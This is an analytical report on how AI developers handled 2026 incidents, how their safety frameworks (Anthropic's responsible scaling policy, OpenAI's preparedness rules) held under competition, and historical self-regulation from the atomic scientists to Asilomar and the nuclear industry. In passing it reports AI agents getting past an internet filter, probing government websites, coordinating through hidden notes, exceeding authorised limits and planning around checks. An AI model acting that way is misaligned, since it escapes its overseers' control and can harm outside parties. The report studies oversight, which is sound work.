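| Flattering version of GPT-4o, 2025 | Users, after testers had felt uneasy | Four days from release to the first explanation, a week to the full one | None | Withdrew the update; behaviour problems can now block a launch |
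| Misuse of OpenAI's own server, May to July 2026 | An internal team in May, responders in June and July | About ten weeks from the first sighting to the first public mention | UN panel, probably from published accounts; METR and Redwood did not cover it | Rebuilt the server in July; staff must now pause a test unless they can show that an alert is false |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | Eight days from the end of the attack, one day after OpenAI made the connection | METR and Redwood on the agents' behaviour; Hugging Face on its own systems; UN panel | Shut down the model most responsible; tightened network controls and extended monitoring |
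| Claude break-ins, 2026 | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Three to four months from the earliest tests, nine days from OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic published its own assessment | Halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training for several weeks |

In three of the four cases, the company disclosed the problem within days of understanding it or starting to look into it. Most of the delay came earlier, when the evidence was already in records but nobody was checking them for the problem. The exception was the trouble on OpenAI's own server, which staff had noticed and partly understood. No customer or victim had seen it, so nobody outside the company was pressing OpenAI to explain it.

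These are also only the well-known cases. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and wants companies to log them systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigation. Such a log might have helped OpenAI. The team that saw agents leaving notes for one another in May would have had somewhere to record it, and the people responding to the alarm on 27 June could have seen that it wasn't the first incident.

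## Whether company safety rules hold under competition

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI told its on-call staff to pause the activity behind a serious alert unless they can quickly show that it is a false alarm. A rule like that is harder to follow when a pause would delay a big release. In safety frameworks, companies make the same kind of promise on a larger scale. Anthropic published the first framework in 2023, and by 2026 some of its promises looked hard to keep.

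### One threshold from start to finish

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a good example of how a framework works, because the company says it has now met it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set this threshold at the point where AI could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant progress in what AI can do, not a doubling of researchers' productivity.

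No single test can show whether a model meets this threshold. Anthropic has to estimate how fast its models are improving and compare that with the pace it would expect without AI's help. It must then judge whether AI plausibly explains a substantial part of the difference, and whether greater acceleration is likely to follow. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as its second author, a model would also meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost.

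Anthropic reported in August that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR saw the unredacted report and calculated from Anthropic's own figures that the factor was 1.97. That is 1.5% below 2, a gap probably smaller than the error in any such estimate. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

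On 10 November Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. It disclosed the decision in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale, and Zinner found no separate announcement. On 9 November it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, and acting on a forecast makes sense here because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time a benchmark shows it.

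But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

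The policy then requires Anthropic to complete ambitious security projects, assess its models' alignment systematically, keep central logs of all critical development work, and use AI to search those logs for threats from staff and AI systems. Its own testers must also become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bounty programmes combined. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had reached a narrower version of this last goal, covering its filters against chemical and biological weapons, on 6 October, almost three months early. If Anthropic reaches the threshold before the other measures are ready, that alone doesn't oblige it to stop training until they are.

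The policy has no separate procedure for exceptions and little need for one, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment and the plans are adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission. Approval from both is required only if the case for going ahead rests largely on the danger that other developers pose anyway. Outside reviewers may publish their disagreement but can't block a decision.

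The same two officers propose changes to the policy itself, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust can appoint four of the seven directors, but NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) explains that all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to neutralise the trust in a dispute over, say, delaying a model by a couple of months for extra tests.

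### How the frameworks spread

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to write such frameworks, and others joined later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve companies had kept the promise. Another six, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, had not, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had never made the promise.

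Legislators then adopted part of the idea. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a framework, and the EU's code of practice asks signatories to give one to the AI Office. All three mostly let each company choose its own thresholds. Anthropic addresses these requirements through public documents that include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so a state can't necessarily enforce a promise in Anthropic's better-known policy.

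Anthropic (2026) says that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones "within a few months". This is one of the main claims behind the race to the top, but the evidence for it is mostly timing, and Google DeepMind took eight months, which is longer than "a few" usually means.

Other causes could explain the same sequence. ARC Evals, the group that became METR, had developed the idea of responsible scaling policies and was promoting it to several companies. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. By the end of October OpenAI had set up a preparedness team and said it was writing its own policy. If Anthropic had published nothing, OpenAI might well have produced something similar.

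*Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and long-term benefit*, a discussion on LessWrong, contains the more careful judgement that Anthropic's policy was "likely a substantial catalyst" for the others. That seems about right, since a published example made it harder for a competitor to call such a policy impractical. But OpenAI didn't copy the contents. It sorted risks into levels from low to critical, while Anthropic modelled its safety levels on those of biological laboratories. Testimony from the people who wrote the later frameworks would be better evidence of Anthropic's influence than publication dates.

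The influence on law is easier to see, because legislators needed something ready-made to require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. But this describes the influence of the frameworks as a group, so it doesn't show what Anthropic's contributed on its own.

### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and her colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed what the twelve frameworks commit companies to. They drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0% to 100%. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas.

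| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best practice of any company on each criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

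The totals are low partly because they are measured against a standard that other industries took decades to reach. The last row is more informative, because a company could score 54% just by copying what at least one competitor already promises. If companies were competing to match each other's best practices, the typical score, which is 18%, should be much closer to 54%.

The scores measure what companies promise rather than what they do, and they involve judgement. Other raters have put Google DeepMind well above Meta because they also looked at published research and test results. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

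A score can miss whether a company's safety rules restrain it, as one case from the study shows. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues don't claim that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had exceeded them, but either way the thresholds did not restrain the company.

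The study rated Anthropic's May 2025 policy, so it doesn't cover version 3.0. In 2026, Rost instead rated whether company pledges amount to legitimate authority, and found that they failed four of six requirements. Rost and SaferAI both found the same weakness, that almost nobody independent of management has a say.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 could have been very expensive to follow. The company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, 2026). In October 2024 Anthropic restated this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

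Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It divides the old requirements into the company's own plans and a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy still requires a company that is clearly ahead to delay, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

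Anthropic gave three main reasons. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. This evidence was enough for Anthropic to take precautions, but it was unlikely to persuade a government or a competitor.

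Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models approached the thresholds, but the US federal government mostly hadn't. Some of the later safeguards may also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND that found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

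A familiar worry is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Anthropic also says it could have nominally kept the old promise by defining the later safety levels so loosely that it was certain to meet them. It chose to change the policy openly instead. That deserves some credit, because outsiders would have found a loose definition harder to notice.

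Critics answered that a promise to pause matters only if it holds when pausing hurts the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's promises worthless. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

How much Anthropic gave up is disputed. The LessWrong discussion, which predates the change, argued that the policy had never strictly required a pause and that its presentation had misled people about this. An earlier version let Anthropic use interim measures to reduce the risk if it couldn't put the next level of safeguards in place immediately. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as one involving a reckless rogue state. By October 2024, a footnote allowed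 it to lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 therefore turned what had started as an emergency exception into the main rule.

The timing counts against Anthropic more than the wording does. The company wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while less careful competitors carried on, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore dropped the pledge before anyone could see whether the company would keep it.

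Anthropic's models had also been getting close to its existing threshold for automated research, which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that it was becoming increasingly hard to rule that out. Two weeks later its new policy set a much higher threshold. The policy kept a requirement to report on whether models could sabotage the company's work, so it did not drop the lower threshold entirely.

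Smaller changes had followed the same course. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year and found it had finished one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it narrowed its next security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, then put the standard into force later that month. Each change may have been sensible by itself, but a company that can rewrite its own rules will tend to decide that a rule it can't meet is a bad rule.

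The best evidence that company safety rules can hold is that Anthropic did put that standard into force, along with a separate one for releasing models. To meet the release standard, the company developed filters that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons, at what it calls a reasonable cost. Some other developers have since introduced similar filters. The policy seems to have worked well when the safeguards were affordable, but this case doesn't show whether it would hold if they were much more expensive.

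Version 3.0 is also hard to reconcile with the promise made in Seoul, where Anthropic and the other signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework has had a clause about competitors since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

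Both companies therefore make some safeguards depend on what others do. OpenAI's requirements apply unless a competitor's bad behaviour excuses it from them, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay applies only in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model capable of automating research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risks.

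Neither condition holds in 2026. The leading American companies are so close together that Anthropic can seldom be sure of a large lead, and it can't easily show that all its competitors are careful. The policy doesn't require a delay when a close competitor may be careless, which is when competition is most dangerous.

OpenAI's version is stricter, but it could still allow a large drop in safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, OpenAI's scored 80, and a careless competitor released a similar model whose safeguards scored 30. The rule would let OpenAI drop to 31, which is still "more protective", unless OpenAI itself judged that this would add to the overall risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the whole industry.

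Conditional promises are reasonable in principle. A company that promises to stop if others do gives them a reason to stop, while one that stops regardless may just fall behind its competitors. But these promises work only if each company can see what the others are doing. This is a reason to build the inspection tools that the July letter's signatories wanted, and the present clauses are weak until those tools exist.

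### What the companies held back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back several times within months, even though the reasoning in version 3.0 implies that a developer in a close race would find it very hard to stop alone.

| What the company held back | What drove the decision | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Early August: OpenAI pauses internal work on Astra that lacks stricter controls | Largely a written rule, after OpenAI could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability | No end date announced; Astra's release began on 3 September |
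| August: OpenAI pauses part of the training of its latest models | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks; its largest planned run restarted on 28 August |
| August: Anthropic halts outside hacking tests and pauses riskier training environments | Its own break-ins, which it found after OpenAI's disclosure | Several weeks for the training environments |
| September: OpenAI pauses training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | New incidents involving its agents | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards; no date given |
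| September: OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests, and researchers' concerns | No new date given when OpenAI shelved it |
| November: Anthropic delays training its next model | A decision by its leaders, with no incident | At least six weeks, to January |

A written rule played a clear part only in the first of these. Once a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, not just before release. The company followed the rule, but it did not delay the product for long. OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after it raised the possibility, in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

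Incidents prompted most of the rest. Accounts differ on what caused the September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that got past an internet filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. By then OpenAI also faced questions from Congress and the Federal Trade Commission, so outside pressure may have contributed.

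GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging case, because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests before the public could use the model. According to Reuters, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. It isn't known whether a written threshold obliged OpenAI to withhold it. Even without one, OpenAI would have had good reason to do so, because it had just suffered the Hugging Face attack.

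Anthropic's delay in November is the hardest to explain by pressure. Anthropic had just told investors in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (2026). More than 80% of its latest quarterly revenue came from models less than six months old. It had also committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers however well it did, so it stood to lose a lot by having no new model to sell.

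Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. Anthropic waited even while its competitor Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Anthropic's policy probably didn't require this pause. The company had just decided that it had met the research threshold, but with Google and OpenAI so close, it could hardly claim a significant lead. In April it had added a sentence to the policy clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best. It used that freedom here, but it could have chosen not to.

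The events of 2026 therefore suggest that companies can show restraint under competition, though only for delays of weeks or a few months. There is little evidence that written rules produce this restraint. OpenAI stopped mostly because something had visibly gone wrong, and a danger without visible signs would not have stopped it in the same way. The frameworks may still have helped indirectly, by making companies build the tests and employ the people who noticed the problems.

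### Whether internal critics keep their jobs

For its safety rules to hold, a company also needs employees whose job is to say when it is breaking them. OpenAI has repeatedly created teams to study its largest risks and then disbanded them.

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team lasted ten months. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team never received that share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. The promise was public and specific, but a faster-growing part of the business wanted the same chips.

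The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were prepared for AI that matches people at most work. Its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the rest of the team. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready. He also wrote that he wanted to be less biased and freer to publish. OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's stated purpose and disbanded it in February 2026. The team's leader became OpenAI's chief futurist.

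Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's members through the company, and safety researchers can have more influence when they work beside the people who build the models. But they then report to managers who have products to deliver. They may also lose the working relationships that Ali and colleagues found ethics staff depend on.

OpenAI's Preparedness team has lasted longer, although its leaders have changed. It runs the tests that the company's framework requires before a major release, so OpenAI can't easily ship a model without it. The Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams produced research and advice that a product manager could ignore. Four teams at one company are too few to prove anything, but they suggest that internal critics are more secure when other teams need their approval to launch.

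Anthropic has kept its post of Responsible Scaling Officer since 2023. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% for documenting the role, while the median company scored zero. The officer must approve the relevant decisions to train or release a model, which is more power than any of OpenAI's disbanded teams had. However, the first two people to hold the post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, are co-founders, and each co-founder's stake is now worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR. Banks usually address such conflicts of interest with an internal audit department that answers to the board instead of to management. Seven of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored zero for internal audit.

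## What earlier scientists and industries achieved by policing themselves

OpenAI's Preparedness team has lasted partly because the company can't easily launch a major model without it. The scientists who tried to restrain the atomic bomb in 1945 had no such leverage over the people they wanted to influence. Biologists in the 1970s and American nuclear utilities in the 1980s had more leverage, and they changed how their fields worked. Chemical companies promised to police themselves too, but there is little sign that the promise reduced their pollution.

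### The atomic scientists

On 1 June 1945, the committee advising the US government on atomic policy concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning. When the news reached the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, the physicist James Franck and six colleagues, including Leo Szilard, replied with *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They asked the government to show the bomb to the world first, in a desert or on a barren island.

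The Franck Report argued that secrecy would protect America for only a few years because other countries knew the physics, and that a surprise nuclear attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement on international control of the weapons. If such control was hopeless, the report argued, America should put off even a demonstration of the bomb, because the arms race would start the next morning and any delay would lengthen America's lead. It suggested that rivals might overcome that lead in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

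Being right about this didn't help them. Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide to Secretary of War Henry Stimson falsely told him that Stimson was away, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, attached a note complaining that the authors had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. Historians don't know whether Stimson read the report.

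Szilard and 69 co-signers then asked President Truman, in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), not to use the bomb unless America had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. In a covering letter, *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (Szilard, 1945), Szilard said the petition rested on "purely moral considerations", though he expected expediency to decide the matter. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before Hiroshima. Officials later listed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, thinks officials probably used the lists for retaliation.

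The signers understood the bomb better than almost anyone in Washington, but the decision was about war and diplomacy, where they had no special standing, as Franck's group admitted in its opening paragraph. Officials could also choose among experts who disagreed, because the government had its own scientific panel, made up of Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. The panel's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) also disclaimed any "special competence" in political and military problems, but saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

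Even the panel got only part of what it wanted. It had recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before it was used and asking how they might cooperate. According to a history published by OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, the advisory committee accepted the panel's view on using the bomb. As for Russia, the committee decided only that Truman should mention a new weapon at the Potsdam conference.

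Secrecy made all this worse, because the scientists couldn't appeal to Congress or the public. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the Franck Report, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall". The scientists had also lost most of their bargaining power. The Army tested the bomb on 16 July, the day before the date on Szilard's petition, so a strike in Chicago would have come too late to stop it.

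Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. He left in December 1944, once it was clear that Germany had given up trying to build one. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls why others with the same motive stayed. Most often they were curious to see whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives, and some feared for their careers. He says most scientists on the project had no moral scruples about it and were content to let others decide.

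Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the project, and security officers made sure it couldn't have much. They confronted his superior with a dossier accusing him of spying. Although they conceded the dossier was worthless, they forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, and he agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Rotblat wrote this account forty years later, and it may simplify what happened. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, his biographer Brown (2025) calls the circumstances "far more complicated" but "no less noble". *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) describes him as the only scientist to walk out, but also reports that some of his own papers contradict parts of the story.

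The scientists had more influence once they could speak freely. Rabinowitch and others founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and the wider scientists' movement helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control the next year. Rotblat helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and he and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

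Some AI insiders are better placed than any of these people were. Coxon could explain his resignation to millions of people, and the heads of AI companies can stop a training run without military approval. Ordinary employees are in a position closer to Szilard's. They can't publish the test results that worry them, and their employer can usually find an equally qualified colleague who disagrees. The atomic scientists also offer them a warning about timing, because they organised only after their work was nearly finished.

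### Recombinant DNA

Biologists started sooner. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can make human cells in a dish cancerous, into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Microbiologists who heard about the plan urged him to stop, and he did. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) explains that many of the people first combining DNA from different organisms were biochemists, who had never learned the usual precautions against infecting themselves or others. The microbiologists' criticism was useful because they could follow the work but had different training. Listening to such critics may be a more practical remedy for blind spots than Agre's years of reading philosophy.

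In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the most worrying experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of the research, to write guidelines and call an international conference.

The signers had no legal power over anyone, but they were asking for a pause in their own work, and their field was small and depended on public money. A supplier of a key enzyme began enclosing a notice that buyers must not use it for the experiments. Britain's Medical Research Council effectively banned them. Smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory the year before and killed two people, so the British public was already nervous.

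The pause lasted until February 1975, when 153 people, mostly molecular biologists but including 16 journalists and four lawyers, met at Asilomar in California. One of the lawyers, Alexander Capron, told Michigan Public (2025) that participants were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work". Some wouldn't call any experiment dangerous because they feared the pause would become permanent. Others feared governments would ban the research if scientists didn't seem to take the danger seriously. Berg later recalled that the debate changed when somebody suggested rating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the precautions to it.

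Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the result.

| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature |
| Low | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets | Most DNA from frogs and other cold-blooded animals |
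| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria | DNA from mammals, which may hide viruses that infect people |
| High | Air locks, showers, treated waste, rigorously tested weak bacteria | Some work with dangerous germs |
| Too great for now | Don't do it | Toxin genes, or DNA from the most dangerous germs |

Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, proposed weakening the bacteria by breeding strains that couldn't live outside a laboratory, so that an escape would matter less. Suppose that one bacterium in a thousand gets past the physical barriers and one in a million can survive outside. If the two are independent, only one in a billion escapes and survives. Berg and colleagues insisted that researchers test the weakened strains before relying on them.

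The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, about sixteen months after the conference. They kept the principle of matching containment to risk, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the conference's rules as the model for the NIH's. The scientists' proposal had thus led to rules that the NIH could enforce by withdrawing grants, though private companies complied only voluntarily. The NIH began loosening the rules in 1978, as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared.

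### What Asilomar left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, said at the start that the conference would not discuss biological warfare or whether anyone should do this research at all. According to Inf'OGM (2025), the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained that same year that the conference had ignored the wider social and ethical implications, including the eventual engineering of human beings. The historian Charles Weiner later wrote that the focus was "on the means, not the ends" (quoted in GMWatch, 2025). Both outlets campaign against genetically modified crops, but Peterson's more neutral account supports the point.

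The guest list had a similar bias. The organisers invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to the radical group Science for the People. When he couldn't come, they turned down the younger member he suggested, saying they wanted senior scientists. Jonathan King of MIT, another critic, also did not attend. Berg and Baltimore believed someone had invited him, but King said nobody had.

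A narrower agenda made agreement easier. In three days the biologists could barely agree on how to handle frog DNA, and they would not have settled the ethics of altering humans. But leaving out weapons looks much worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to use genetic engineering in biological weapons. The public also became involved in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT while a panel of ordinary residents studied it. The city then let the research go ahead with extra precautions, which suggests that scientists had less to fear from outsiders than they thought.

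The fiftieth-anniversary meeting, held at Asilomar in February 2025, opened with a mock burial of the first one. About 75 people threw sand into a pit on the beach, according to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* describes the participants as a broader group than in 1975, and Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* notes that 60 of them were younger "next-generation leaders". They discussed biological weapons, AI and the release of engineered organisms, so the organisers largely accepted the old complaint about the agenda.

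It's less clear that a wider meeting achieves as much. The participants produced 27 statements called "entreaties", according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The entreaties aren't binding, and 27 of them are harder for a funding agency to adopt than one list of containment levels.

Opinions of the original Asilomar conference still differ. Matthew Cobb, who attended the anniversary, credits Asilomar and genetic engineering with modern insulin, which comes from engineered microbes (Cobb, 2025, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*). *Taking responsibility*, an anniversary essay, is harsher and argues that scientists who govern themselves secure their freedom in the short run but eventually provoke distrust. Both could be true, since a rule can prevent accidents and still annoy people who had no part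 in writing it.

AI companies have borrowed the central idea of Asilomar, matching safeguards to estimated danger, for their safety frameworks, but the comparison is weaker in other respects. The biologists gave up some experiments during a seven-month pause, but few of them had investors waiting. They could start with strict rules and relax them as knowledge improved, because the organisms stayed much the same, whereas AI developers have to contain a more capable system every few months. Bacteria also don't look for ways to escape containment. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that older safeguards break down when the system being inspected can read the check and plan around it, and OpenAI's agents had done roughly that in July.

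### The chemical industry

In December 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies elsewhere feared for their reputations and expected stricter laws. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members promised to follow principles and codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies. They assessed their own progress, and in the programme's early years no outsider had to check it.

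In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the promise made a difference. They followed some 3,600 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, covering the years before and after the programme began. A small minority of the firms were members, including most of the largest.

The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, to which American law requires factories above a certain size to report their releases of listed chemicals every year. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

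They found that firms with relatively high emissions were more likely to join. That alone wouldn't count against the programme, since the dirtiest firms have the most to improve. But after the programme started, members didn't improve faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested that they improved more slowly.

Members' emissions fell during those years, so the association could truthfully advertise progress. But emissions also fell at other companies as laws tightened and equipment improved. Without comparing the two groups, an observer would easily have credited Responsible Care with a decline that was happening anyway.

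King and Lenox attributed the result to the absence of sanctions. All members shared the programme's good name, whatever each of them did. Suppose one of 150 members spends $5 million on cleaner equipment, which raises the value of the industry's reputation by $30 million. If the members share that gain equally, the firm gets back $200,000. It would do better to keep its money and let the others clean up. A dirty firm also has a special reason to join, because membership makes it look like the clean ones. Peer pressure might have countered this, but the association rarely had hard evidence about who was falling behind, and it didn't expel the laggards.

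The study relied on emissions that companies reported themselves, and a programme could reduce the risk of explosions without reducing everyday pollution. Firms that joined may also have differed from the rest in ways that size and industry don't capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for that in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data up to 2001, and got a worse result. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s, so neither study provides much evidence about the programme in its later form.

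Of the four precedents, this one looks most like the AI frameworks before governments began writing them into law. AI companies also adopted written codes while expecting regulation, judged their own compliance, and faced few consequences if they fell short, as Mistral and Zhipu did after Seoul. But nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study on AI companies today, because no law has produced ten years of comparable figures on every developer's accidents.

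### The nuclear power industry

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 began with minor faults, including a valve that stuck open. Much the same thing had happened eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators caught it in time, but the operators in Pennsylvania had not learned of the lesson. Before the end of the year, the American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to make sure such warnings were shared across the industry. Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

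The political scientist Joseph Rees studied how the nuclear power industry policed itself in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title comes from how the industry saw its position after Three Mile Island. Executives believed that one more serious accident anywhere could lead the public to close all the plants, so well-run utilities had a strong interest in how badly run ones behaved.

INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff from other utilities, spends about two weeks watching people work, checking maintenance and interviewing managers. The visiting staff know where to look because they run the same kind of plant, and they take ideas back to their own. INPO's teams compare a plant with the best practice in the industry, which is a higher standard than the rules government inspectors mostly check.

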